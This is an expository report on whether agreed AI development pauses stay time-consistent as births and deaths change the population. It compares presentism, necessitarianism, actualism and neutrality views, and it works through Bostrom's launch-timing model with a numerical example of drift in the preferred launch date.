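# Time inconsistency of AI pacing compromises as generations turn over

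## What an AI pacing compromise is, and when it counts as time-inconsistent

An AI pacing compromise is an agreed schedule for slowing, pausing or resuming AI development that falls between the schedules two moral views would each choose. One view judges the pace of AI by what is good for people now alive, and the other by what is good for the whole long-term future. They disagree about when the launch should happen, meaning when someone deploys superintelligent AI. Such a system would be far more capable than people and might cure ageing and most disease, but it might also kill everyone. The launch risk is the probability that a launch at a given date kills everyone, and it falls as safety work proceeds.

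Suppose the two sides agree today on a 40-year pause, with a review in year 20. By the review, many people who were alive at the signing have died, and everyone under 20 has been born since. Safety research has gone about as well as the negotiators forecast, and the reviewers share the negotiators' moral views. The negotiators counted the interests of everyone alive in year 0, but a reviewer who counts the interests of everyone alive in year 20 in the same way may choose a different launch date. The review then creates pressure to end the pause early or extend it, without any new discovery or change in moral views.

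### The two moral positions

The existing-people view is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only through how it affects particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. It counts only the people alive when each choice is made, and some of them will die during any delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Surgeons get better with time, but the patient may die waiting. Because he assumes that a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400, the best delay in his models is usually no more than a few years and rarely reaches ten.

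The longtermist view gives great weight to all future people, including those whose existence depends on our choices. Its case for patience builds on an argument that at first seems to favour haste. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion lives. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being would therefore seem obliged to hurry.

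But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percentage point of extinction risk is therefore as bad, in expectation, as losing one per cent of the future, which is ten million years if the future lasts a billion. This is why Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The conclusion holds even if the star counts are far off, because the argument only requires the future to be very long compared with the delay. The delay must also improve safety, so a longtermist has no reason to keep waiting if safety work stalls.

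Bostrom also argued that, for a person-affecting utilitarian, the importance of preventing extinction depends on whether anyone now alive will live to enjoy a settled cosmos. If nobody will, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each existing person. Across the six billion people alive in 2003, that would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, which is very important but not overriding. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some present people survive that long below one per cent, and the benefits to those people could be enormous. They would then have a strong interest in avoiding extinction and an equally strong one in still being alive when the benefits arrive. When speed and safety conflict, a person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian always chooses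 safety.

In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Bostrom points out that the person-affecting principle excludes future people only in practice, because any choice with large effects on the future also changes which people are conceived, and so makes no particular future person better or worse off. This matters for long pauses. A child born in year 5 of a pause carries no weight in year 0, but in year 20 the same principle counts her in full, because she is then fifteen and has a life of her own to lose or prolong.

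### Why the bargain is a date, and how distant a date

In discussion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom called the existing-people view a possible component of a more complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for rival moral views get seats according to each view's credibility and bargain over policy. A pacing compromise can therefore arise between two camps of people, or inside a single government that is unsure which view is right. The existing-people view can also differ from what existing people want. Bostrom observes that an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that people may care about generations that do not yet exist.

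The bargain is over a date or a length of time because the models reduce the disagreement to one quantity, the time until launch. If the existing-people view favours a launch in year 8 and the longtermist view favours one in year 200, and each side likes a date less the further it is from its favourite, then both prefer a date in between to the other side's first choice. The parties can also check a length of time without first agreeing on the moral standing of the unborn. Real deployment may be gradual, and Bostrom grants that treating it as a discrete event is a simplification, but he expects the same trade-offs to carry over.

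Proposed AI pauses and slowdowns vary widely in length. The open letter of 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, and in 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability, but not a halt, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. Eli Lifland, speaking for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence built with anything like present methods as almost certain doom,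 propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom reads them as favouring an eventual launch after a very long delay.

Turnover, the replacement of the original cohort by people born later, matters only towards the long end of this range. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people die during a two-year slowdown. That is about 1.5 per cent of the world's population, so the people who end the slowdown are nearly the same people who began it. Over 40 years, the same rate gives about 2.5 billion deaths.

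### What counts as time inconsistency

A moral view is time-inconsistent if its recommendation later changes even though the view itself has not changed and nobody has learned anything unexpected. Let V₀(T) be the value that a view assigns in year 0 to a launch in year T, and V₂₀(T) the value that it assigns in year 20 to that same launch. If V₀(40) > V₀(20) but V₂₀(20) > V₂₀(40), the view favours waiting until year 40 when the compromise is signed, but favours ending the pause early when it is reviewed in year 20. The reversal can also lengthen the pause, if the view ranks a launch in year 40 above one in year 60 at the signing but below it at the review.

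This definition depends heavily on foresight. Negotiators in year 0 know from life tables that most of the very old will have died by year 20, and they know that more than two billion children will have been born by then. They can therefore predict the turnover, unlike deaths from a plague. In a chapter of Roussos and Bowman (2021), *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, the philosopher Katie Steele shows why predictable changes are the troubling ones. Someone who cares little today about eating oysters in two weeks' time sells her right to them cheaply. Two weeks later she wants them badly and buys them back at a high price. If the change was predictable, a trader could have arranged her loss from the start, but nobody could have done so if her tastes had shifted without warning.

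Many changes of schedule involve no inconsistency. Suppose the pause ends in year 20 because new tests show the system to be much safer than anyone expected. Bostrom models a case of this kind, in which decision-makers start out not knowing whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. They set a policy in advance of launching soon if the tests go well and continuing safety work if they go badly, so changing the launch date in response to the results is consistent with their plan.

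A schedule may also include planned changes of pace. For many of his scenarios, Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology is available and then pausing before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A government that adopts this plan and slows down at that point is doing what it always intended. In another case, voters may replace a longtermist government with one that counts only existing people. The recommendation then changes because the new government holds a different view, and each view may be consistent over time.

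Impatience is a harder case because it can produce true time inconsistency. People who accept a wait when it is decades away may find the same wait intolerable once the benefits are close. But this can happen even in a group with no births or deaths, so impatience is a separate cause from turnover. At a real review, several causes would be at work together. To separate out the effect of evidence, it helps to ask whether the negotiators would have written the new date themselves if they had known in year 0 everything the reviewers know. If so, the revision is a response to evidence; if they would have kept the old date, it comes from turnover, impatience or a new moral outlook.

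Time inconsistency is arguably not always a fault. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends a moral duty that is time-inconsistent. He imagines someone in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and another that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. Lloyd holds that the duty to save people weakens the further away in time they are, but never falls below a certain floor. If both strikes were centuries further off, both duties would be close to the floor, and the agent should save the 6,000 because there are more of them. As the earlier strike approaches, her duty to the 5,000 becomes the stronger one, though she has learned nothing new. Lloyd accepts this result, and adds that she has some moral reason to commit herself in advance to saving the 6,000,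 especially if she expects to be conscientious later. The reversal in his example comes from the passage of time alone, whereas during a long AI pause the population also changes.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

*Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) separates three properties that economists often conflate by treating time consistency as the same thing as a constant discount rate.

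Stationarity requires that, in judgements made on a single day, only the gap between two dates matters, not how far off they are. In Steele's example, Amisha prefers oysters this week to oysters next week exactly as strongly as she prefers oysters next week to oysters the week after.

Time invariance requires a person's judgements to stay the same from one day to another, when delays are counted from the day of each judgement. For example, a student might prefer 105 dollars in a week to 100 dollars today. She satisfies time invariance in this case if, a month later, she still prefers 105 dollars in a week to 100 dollars that day.

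A person is time-consistent if her preferences about what happens on given calendar dates don't change with the day on which she judges them. In Steele's example, Margot is in the last week of her summer holiday. She loves oysters now but doesn't care about having them once she is back at work, and when she returns to work, she still doesn't care about them. Her preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, but they are time-consistent because her view of eating oysters on any given date stays the same, and no trader can exploit her.

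Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third, so someone who is time-consistent either has both of the others or lacks both. He tested the distinction on economics students, who chose between 100 dollars and a somewhat different sum a week later. They chose first with the 100 dollars payable immediately, then with it payable in four weeks, and again once the four weeks had passed. More than half of the 117 students in the main analysis were time-consistent, and about a quarter of those were not stationary. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a special pull towards immediate rewards could not explain their reversals. These proportions are little evidence about decisions on the scale of a pause, but the logical relation between the properties still applies. A view that implies rejecting an immediate launch in year 0 and accepting one in year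 40 violates time invariance, because its verdict on launching immediately depends on the date. It is still time-consistent if it already implied in year 0 that the later launch should be accepted, because the launch risk would have fallen by then.

A group can reverse itself even when none of its members does. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, illustrate this with twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty. A time-consistent planner divides it equally and leaves for good. A time-invariant planner returns ten years later, finds that Ada has spent most of her share, and divides what remains equally, taking from Bertha. Neither twin's preferences have changed, but the planner has applied the same weights again. To stay consistent, she would have had to reduce Ada's weight relative to Bertha's over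 time.

Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha. They contrast her case with a national oil deposit that lasts for generations, where the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. Past and future citizens have no voice in that decision, so it is more realistic to assume that each generation judges afresh, whatever the moral merits of doing so. Even then, the judgements stay time-invariant only if successive generations have the same make-up. A 40-year pause resembles both cases. It starts as a settlement among a fixed set of people, like the twins' inheritance, but by year 20 the decision has passed to a population with different members and perhaps a different mix of ages, as with the oil.

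## Whose interests count at each date

Person-affecting views differ on which members of this changing population count. On some views, only people alive when the choice is made count. On others, only people who will exist whatever is decided count, and on others, everyone who will actually exist counts. Someone who lives from the signing through to the review counts on all of these views, but they differ on people born after the signing.

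### The main person-affecting views

Philosophers call the existing-people view presentism. At the signing, it counts everyone alive, from newborns to people with a week to live. In year 20, it counts the survivors and everyone born since.

People who have died since the signing are no longer counted, but this doesn't change the ranking of later launch dates if the signers rank them by adding up each person's expected gains. Someone who dies in year 10 gains nothing from a launch in year 20 or year 40, so counting her wouldn't affect how those two dates compare. People born since the signing can change the ranking because they are now counted.

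Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whatever the decision-makers choose, including people not yet alive, whom presentism excludes. A commenter on the forum post *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* imagines the last creature on Earth, who can either wreck the planet or leave it pristine. In either case, an alien will soon be born far away and then come to live on Earth. Wrecking the planet is bad under necessitarianism but doesn't matter under presentism, because the alien does not exist yet. In a pause, the nearest equivalent to the alien is a child in the womb on the day of the signing. By year 20, everyone born during the pause exists whatever the reviewers do, so necessitarianism counts them all.

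Under necessitarianism, whose interests count also depends on the available options. Suppose the signers are choosing only between a launch in year 20 and one in year 40, and events would be identical until year 20. A child born in year 5 would then exist either way, so her interests count from the start. If an immediate launch is also possible, her existence depends on the choice, and her interests don't count.

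Actualism counts everyone who will in fact exist, now or later. The philosopher W. V. Quine held a view of this kind, on which the interests of future people matter but those of merely possible people do not. The group that actualism counts stays the same as the years pass, but it depends on the decision itself. Suppose that people alive at the signing would get 10 units of well-being from a short pause and 8 from a long one. Each pause would also produce its own set of children, who would get 5 units. If the parties choose the short pause, only its children are actual, so the short pause scores 15 and the long one 8. If they choose the long pause, it scores 13 and the short one 10. Whichever pause the parties choose scores higher, so actualism can't help them decide between the two.

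*The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) defines normative variance as the possibility that what someone ought to do depends on what she would do. It also mentions a case from Caspar Hare in which an agent must create either Alice or Bob, and either would have a miserable life. Under actualism, either choice is wrong, because only the interests of the person actually created count.

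Neutrality views treat creating a happy person as neither good nor bad in itself, but count her fully when she will exist whichever option is chosen. Greaves's *Population axiology* traces the idea to Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Comparativism is one way to make the idea precise. Elliott Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* explains that comparativism treats people as extra if they exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared. The good lives of extra people don't count in the way that other people's do.

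Neutrality views need not change their rankings over time, because they compare whole histories. Greaves notes that population ethics deals in "timeless" states of affairs, which run from the remote past to the remote future. Suppose two histories share the first 20 years of a pause, but the launch comes in year 20 in one and year 40 in the other. A child born in year 5 exists in both, so her interests count whether someone compares the histories in year 0 or in year 20. People who will be born only if the launch comes in year 40 are extra on both dates, so the ranking stays the same.

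| View | Who counts at the signing | Who counts in year 20 | What can change the membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Everyone alive | Survivors and everyone born since | The date |
| Necessitarianism | Everyone alive, and anyone certain to be born whatever the parties choose | Survivors, everyone born since, and anyone certain to be born | The date and the remaining options |
| Actualism | Everyone who will ever live, given what the parties in fact do | The same people | The choice itself |
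| Neutrality (comparing two histories) | Everyone who exists in both histories | The same people | Nothing, for the same two histories |

Neutrality views also differ over whether the good lives of extra people can justify harming anyone else. On what Thornley calls hard views, they never can. On soft views, they can make such harm permissible but never obligatory. A soft view might therefore allow the signers to accept a longer, safer pause that leaves them somewhat worse off, for the sake of people who will exist only if humanity survives.

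### People who owe their existence to the pause

A pause changes which people are born. Two engineers who would have met at an AI laboratory never meet, because the treaty has closed it. They form couples with other people instead. Even couples who would have married anyway conceive on different days, and so from a different egg and sperm. After a few years, most of the children born would not have existed without the pause.

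This raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Suppose a girl is born in year 8 to parents who met because of the pause. She has a painful illness that a superintelligent system might have cured, but her life is well worth living. An early launch would not have been better for her, because she would not have existed. Many person-affecting views hold that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, and that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. On these views, the early launch would not have been better on her account.

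In year 20, however, she is twelve, and her existence does not depend on what the reviewers choose. She therefore has as full a stake in the rest of the pause as anyone born before it, even though she has no complaint about its first eight years.

That reasoning assumes a narrow view, which treats the girl and the child who would have been born in her place as two unrelated people. A wide view first matches each person with herself across outcomes, then pairs as many of the remaining people as possible. If a healthy child is born under one schedule and a different, unhealthy child under another, a wide view treats the two as counterparts and prefers the first schedule, other things being equal. A wide necessitarian can therefore count many unborn children at the signing, so the membership changes less by year 20. But she can count only as many as will be born under every option, and a launch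 that kills everyone leaves none to pair. Thornley notes that philosophers have not settled how person-affecting views should deal with risk, and launch risk is central here. Presentism has no wide version because it counts only people alive now.

Which treaty is signed can also affect who is born. Couples who expect cures for most diseases in year 20 may have children at different times from couples who expect to wait until year 40. Signers who compare a 20-year treaty with a 40-year one are therefore comparing two largely different sets of children, while reviewers who later consider breaking the 40-year treaty are comparing two futures for the same children. A narrow neutrality view may give those children little weight in the choice between treaties and full weight in the decision whether to break one. Because the signers and reviewers compare different pairs of histories, the view has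 not reversed its ranking of any pair, though the change in weight would look like drift.

### The money-pump dispute

A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable to a person but together leave her where she began, with less money. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* constructs one from three worlds. Alice won't exist in World 1, will be slightly happy in World 2, and will be very happy in World 3. Someone who holds the simple neutrality intuition accepts one cent to move from World 1 to World 2, since creating Alice is neutral. She then pays a dollar to move to World 3, since making Alice happier is good. Finally, she accepts another cent to return to World 1, since whether Alice exists is again neutral, and ends up 98 cents poorer.

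A commenter replied that each main family of person-affecting views avoids the loss. Presentists won't pay the dollar because Alice does not exist yet, and necessitarians won't pay it because she need never exist. Actualists can refuse to return to World 1, because if they refuse, Alice will exist and her happiness will count. Harm-minimisation views, which measure how far each person falls short of the best life she could have had, reject the first trade because Alice would be worse off in World 2 than in World 3. The original poster accepted the reply but thought the simple intuition was closer to what most people believe. The commenter concluded that the argument should lead people to a better person-affecting view, and that other arguments would be needed to make them give up such views altogether.

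The simple intuition's rankings are circular, so someone who holds it would accept all three trades in a single afternoon, even without any drift. According to the post, a person can avoid the pump by choosing a whole plan at once, using a rule that ignores happy people who don't exist under every plan, though this rule has other problems. For a pause, following such a rule would mean choosing among complete schedules, whereas the pump requires a series of separate decisions, such as yearly reviews.

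Another commenter changed the timing so that Alice is born after the first trade and before the second. A presentist who made the first trade will now pay the dollar for the second, because Alice is alive. The presentist will refuse the third trade, which would mean killing Alice. This stops the cycle but leaves her 99 cents poorer, in a world she would have rejected at the start, when Alice didn't yet exist and so didn't count. If she foresees this, she should refuse the first trade.

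Children are also born between one decision and the next during a pause. Suppose the signers' first choice is a launch in year 20, followed by year 10 and then year 40. If they can fix the date permanently, they choose year 20. But if the date is reviewed every year, the reviewers in year 20 may prefer year 40 because they now count the children born during the pause. Signers who foresee this may settle for year 10. Losing their first choice depends on both a change in who counts and a later opportunity to act on that change.

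Gustafsson finds a related problem for actualism. In his example, going up at the first choice gives Alice a well-being of 3, and Bob never exists. Going down leads to a second choice, between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5, or giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. Alice could stand for the people alive at the signing and Bob for those born during a pause. Going up is then an immediate launch, going down is a pause, and the second choice takes place at the review. At the review both count, so an actualist who adds up well-being picks 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob. Anyone who foresees this at the signing launches immediately, because Alice then gets 3 instead of 2. Alice is then the only person who counts, since Bob never exists, but a pause followed by the other choice at the review would have given her 4.

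If the parties could choose among all three outcomes at once, they would avoid the problem created by the sequence, but actualism would still suffer from normative variance because its verdict would depend on what they chose. After an immediate launch, only Alice would count, and actualism would imply that they should have given her 4. After either of the other choices, it would favour 2 and 5. Presentists benefit more from deciding once. At the signing they count only Alice, so they would choose the outcome that gives her 4, and there would be no review at which to abandon it.

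### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley raises a more general challenge in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, arguing against every view that permits but does not require us to create a happy person, other things being equal. The argument starts from a choice between creating Amy, who would have a barely good life (level 1), and Bobby, who would have a wonderful one (level 100). A narrow view permits either choice, and a wide view requires us to create Bobby.

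Thornley challenges narrow views by adding the option of creating both people at level 10. If a narrow view still permits creating Amy alone at level 1, it permits a choice that is worse for her than an alternative in which both people have equally good lives. If it permits creating both, it allows us to lower Bobby's level from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life. The remaining answer is that we must create only Bobby. But then adding an option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

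This third answer could make a pause schedule unstable even without turnover, because launch dates are no longer options once they pass. The signers might rule out one schedule because a second was available, even though they shouldn't have chosen the second either. Once the second schedule's launch date has passed, the reviewers may find the first permissible. Under a narrow view that works this way, the verdict on a schedule depends on which options remain, so it can change as time passes without any new evidence.

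Wide views avoid this trilemma but face a problem when choices come in sequence. In the case that Thornley calls Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first decide whether to create Amy at level 1, then whether to create Bobby at level 100. A person-affecting view makes each decision optional when it stands alone. But creating Amy and then declining to create Bobby has the same result for them as creating Amy instead of Bobby, which a wide view forbids when we must choose between them in a single decision.

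A permissive wide view allows the sequence. Thornley tests it with two levers, one that creates Amy and another that prevents Bobby's existence. The view permits pulling one and then the other, but forbids pulling both if they are tied together so that the only options are both or neither. Olle Risberg suggested in reply that tying the levers also removes the options of creating both people or neither, and that this may be what matters. Thornley answers with four buttons, one for each combination. Risberg's reply implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even when we could press the button for Bobby alone, which goes against the spirit of a wide view.

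An artificial example of a pause has the same structure. Suppose one schedule would produce a generation with barely good lives and prevent a later, flourishing generation from existing, while another would do the reverse. If an assembly chooses between them in a single vote, a wide view requires it to choose the flourishing generation. If it instead votes on the first generation now and on the second in year 20, a permissive wide view lets it reach the forbidden result in two permissible steps, by creating the first generation and then preventing the second, even though the lives at stake are the same.

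A restrictive wide view forbids the sequence however the choices are divided, so the later decision depends on the earlier one. Thornley imagines advising a friend who is thinking of having a child. On the restrictive view, we would have to ask about her past decisions. If she already has a child with a worse life than the new one would have, she must have the new child. If she once declined to have a happier child, she must not have this one, even if its life would be wonderful. Similarly, the reviewers in year 20 would need to know which generations their predecessors had chosen to bring about before they could judge their options.

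Some wide views might forbid the sequence only if the agent foresaw the second choice. This would cover most pauses, since the signers know that a review is coming. But Thornley finds the advice to the friend no more plausible if she foresaw her later choice. He also offers a proof that every wide view must let either the tying of the levers or past choices affect what is permissible. If tying the levers makes no difference, it is wrong to pull the second lever after the first. If past choices make no difference either, it is always wrong to pull the second lever, so we are always required to create Bobby, which person-affecting views deny.

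The dilemma has limits as an argument about pauses. Thornley's cases hold everything else equal, but the launch date also affects whether existing people survive. Thornley also allows that past choices can matter in other settings, such as resolute choice, in which a person keeps to a plan even where she would have chosen differently without it. The argument therefore doesn't show that reviewers should ignore the treaty they inherited.

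### The case for letting concern shift

A presentist can accept that her recommendation changes and deny that this is a mistake. A girl who is twelve in year 20 did not exist in year 0. A reviewer in year 20 who refused to count her, so as to agree with the signers, would be using an outdated list of people. Similarly, a doctor who cares for whoever is on her ward will have different priorities next month, and nobody thinks she has changed her principles. But the comparison also suggests an objection, because we would blame the doctor if she used up next month's medicine on today's patients, knowing that others are coming.

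Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives the presentist some support. It describes a person who in the morning would rather see *Hamilton* and by the afternoon would rather see *In the Heights*. She pays a little for a ticket to *Hamilton*, then pays again to switch to *In the Heights*, which she could have had for free. Pettigrew doesn't take this loss as proof of irrationality, as economists often do. She would have avoided it if she had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if a friend had offered her a ticket in the morning with no chance to switch, that steadier preference would have led her to choose worse by the standards she actually held that morning. There is no single standpoint from which to judge both of her preferences, so the loss alone doesn't show that either was mistaken.

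He applies this to people who give their present self more weight than their past or future selves. As time passes, a different self becomes the present one, so the person's decisions change. He resists the demand for fixed, equal weights because such weights could make people feel alienated from their own decisions. The presentist's position has the same form, with generations in place of selves.

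Pettigrew also argues that we have little reason to expect the particular trades that would exploit us. But the parties to a pause can expect the sequence of choices that would exploit them, because they know that children will be born and may have written the review date into the treaty. His example also involves one person, who bears the loss from her own change of mind, whereas a change during a pause may benefit one group and harm another.

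Presentism also faces a difficulty at the boundary between people who exist now and people who don't yet. *Persons, Populations, and Value* (Kowalczyk 2020) discusses two examples from John Broome. In one, we can save a premature baby by making her older sibling somewhat worse off. In the other, we can create a baby by making the sibling worse off by the same amount. The examples differ only in that the premature baby has already existed for a very short time, yet many people think this difference is decisive. When a pause is signed, a presentist gives full weight to a child born the night before and none to a child born the next morning. A commenter on the money-pump post described a presentist who knows that Alice's mother has gone into labour, but who has to phone the hospital to check whether Alice has been born before deciding whether to pay for Alice's happiness.

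Another participant replied that only presentists have this problem. Necessitarians face something similar before conception, when the child's identity is still open, but they learn something new once it is settled. The reply helps less with a long pause, because the signers can forecast roughly how many children will be born and how old they will be in year 20, even though they cannot know which children these will be. A reviewer who adds up interests needs little more than that to choose a date.

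## How births and deaths move the preferred launch date

The numbers and ages of people born during a pause affect the preferred launch date through the death rate, the yearly probability of dying from causes other than AI. People who are likely to die soon lose more by waiting than people with decades ahead of them, and each year of a pause adds young people to the group that the existing-people view counts. But the preferred date moves only if old people die at a higher rate than young people, and the simplest model of launch timing leaves out this difference.

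### Bostrom's timing model

In the base version of Bostrom's 2026 model, launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant proportion each year, so a launch in year T kills everyone with probability p(T) = p₀·e^(−rT). If safety work removes 3 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.0305. Until the launch, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from world life expectancy, about 73, and rounding to 40 remaining years. A successful launch cuts the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The lower rate applies to everyone because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence can rejuvenate the old.

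The planner chooses T to maximise a person's expected remaining years of life:

E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) · (1 − p(T))/m₁

The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

At the best date, a little more waiting does exactly as much harm as good. During an extra year, a fraction m₀ of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. In return, the launch risk falls by r·p. The survivors also live through the extra year itself, which is worth a fraction m₁ of a life after the launch. Harm and benefit are equal when m₀(1 − p) = r·p + m₁, so the planner should launch when the risk has fallen to

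p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is the risk threshold, below which the group gains nothing by waiting. If the risk is already below it, the planner launches at once. When the risk falls by 3 per cent a year, the threshold is 44 per cent, and a risk that starts at 80 per cent takes 19.8 years to reach it. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is only 19 per cent, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more. A risk that starts at 50 per cent then takes 9.4 years to reach the threshold.

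Turnover does not change this rule. For a person alive in year 0, the value of a launch after year 20 equals the years she expects to live before year 20, plus her chance of reaching year 20 times the value of that launch to someone alive then. Those expected years and that chance are the same for every launch date after year 20, so she ranks those dates the same way as someone alive in year 20.

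Children born in the meantime don't change the preferred launch date either. In this model, a five-year-old and a 95-year-old both die at a rate of 1/40 a year, so they have the same expected remaining life and the same best launch date. Counting the five-year-old increases the total but doesn't change which date is best.

Economists have a similar result in the Blanchard–Yaari model of "perpetual youth", where people face a constant chance of death and don't care about their children. The blog post *discounting ethics in macroeconomics* (2012) points out that a planner who served only the living generations in that model would discount the future as they do, at a rate equal to their impatience plus their chance of death. Because this rate is constant, the planner would have no reason to revise the plan as time passes. The post's author had seen no papers that used such a planner, and suspected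 that economists found it morally abhorrent to ignore the unborn.

### When the death rate rises with age

*A life cycle overlapping generations model* replaces the constant chance of death with a realistic one that depends on age, and gets drastically different responses to economic shocks. In *Trading Off Generations*, Traeger gives people finite lives for a related reason: a climate policy model with a constant chance of death has no life cycle.

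For launch timing, the change requires only one new quantity. Let H be the average death rate, at the launch date, of the people whom the planner counts and who are still alive. An extra year of waiting now costs H(1− p) instead of m₀(1 − p), and the benefits are as before. The threshold becomes

p = (H − m₁)/(H + r)

The higher H is, the faster a group is dying and the more risk it accepts. In the base model, H equals m₀ for every group at every date.

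If the death rate rises with age, H depends on when the planning takes place. Signers in year 0 considering a launch in year 25 count only people who will be at least 25 by then. Reviewers in year 20 considering the same launch count everyone who will be at least five. Their group includes the survivors from the signers' group and the people born in those 20 years, so its average death rate is lower. The reviewers therefore accept less risk and prefer a later date. Births alone cause this change, because the signers had already allowed for deaths.

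### A worked example

The figures in this illustration were computed for this report and are not results from Bostrom's paper. Suppose the same number of children are born each year and a person aged a dies at a rate of 1/(120 − a) per year. The rate is 1/120 for a newborn, 1/60 at age 60 and 1/20 at age 100, and nobody lives past 120. Population size and age structure then stay constant, and the average person has 40 years left to live, as in Bostrom's model. People aged x or more die at an average rate of 2/(120 − x) per year, which is 1/60 for the whole population (x = 0).

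If signers in year 0 plan a launch in year T, the people they count will be at least T years old by then, so H = 2/(120 − T). If the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by 3 per cent a year, it meets their threshold in year 23.5. Later planners use the same formula with a lower minimum age.

| When the planning takes place | Preferred launch date | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 (the signing) | Year 23.5 | 39% |
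| Year 10 | Year 25.2 | 37% |
| Year 20 | Year 26.9 | 35% |
| The launch date itself | Year 28.2 | 34% |

In year 23.5, planners who choose again want to wait another four years, and after that about eight months more. Each postponement is shorter than the last because it adds fewer newcomers. The postponements stop in year 28.2, when the planners count everyone alive and the risk meets the threshold for the whole population.

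The best dates for individuals are much further apart. By the same formula, someone aged 80 at the signing does best with a launch in year 13, a 50-year-old with one in year 23, and a newborn with one in year 36. A child born in year 20 does best with a launch in about year 41. Bostrom notes that the elderly should prefer earlier dates, other things being equal, because they are less likely to survive a delay. By year 23.5, people born since the signing make up 35 per cent of the population, and including their interests moves the average later.

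The original cohort loses little from the postponement. Its average chance of living to see a successful launch is 39.4 per cent with a launch in year 23.5 and 38.7 per cent with one in year 28.2. More of its members die while waiting, but those who survive face a safer launch. Because a success is worth 1,400 years, even this small difference reduces each member's expected years of life by about seven, out of about 570.

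Faster safety progress shrinks the drift because the risk takes little extra time to fall to a modestly lower threshold. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the signers prefer to launch in year 11.8, and the launch comes in year 12.7.

In these examples, the drift is roughly proportional to the length of the pause. It lengthens the planned wait by about 20 per cent when the risk falls by 3 per cent a year, and by about 7 per cent when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. A two-year pause would therefore run over by two to five months, which is likely to matter less than ordinary errors in estimating the risk. The drift also has a limit, since no planner in the example prefers a date later than year 28.2.

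The size of the drift depends on how people value future years. Bostrom also considers planners who discount future life by 3 per cent a year. This adds 0.03 to the denominator of the threshold, so they accept less risk and wait longer. In the slower example, the signers' date becomes year 35.4, and the launch comes in year 44.4. A constant discount rate doesn't make anyone's plans inconsistent, so turnover accounts for the whole nine-year gap. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, as in another of Bostrom's variants, people lose more by waiting, and the two dates become years 20.3 and 22.3.

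### How much turnover to expect

The real population is growing and ageing. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces United Nations projections of 8.23 billion people in 2025, over 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion by 2058. According to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*, births will stay between about 130 and 140 million a year over the coming decades. *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, uses the same projections and puts births in 2026 at about 132.5 million.

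These figures are minimums for how many people alive in 2025 will still be alive at a later date. They come from subtracting every birth since 2025 from the projected population. Some of those children will also have died by then, so the true number of survivors must be somewhat higher.

| Length of pause from 2025 | Births during the pause | Projected population | Original cohort still alive, at least | Original cohort dead, at most | Original cohort dead in the worked example |
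|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.26–0.28 billion | 8.4 billion | 8.1 billion | 2% | 3% |
| 10 years | 1.3–1.4 billion | 8.9 billion | 7.5 billion | 9% | 16% |
| 20 years | 2.6–2.8 billion | 9.4 billion | 6.6 billion | 20% | 31% |
| 40 years | 5.2–5.6 billion | At least 10 billion | 4.4 billion | 47% | 56% |

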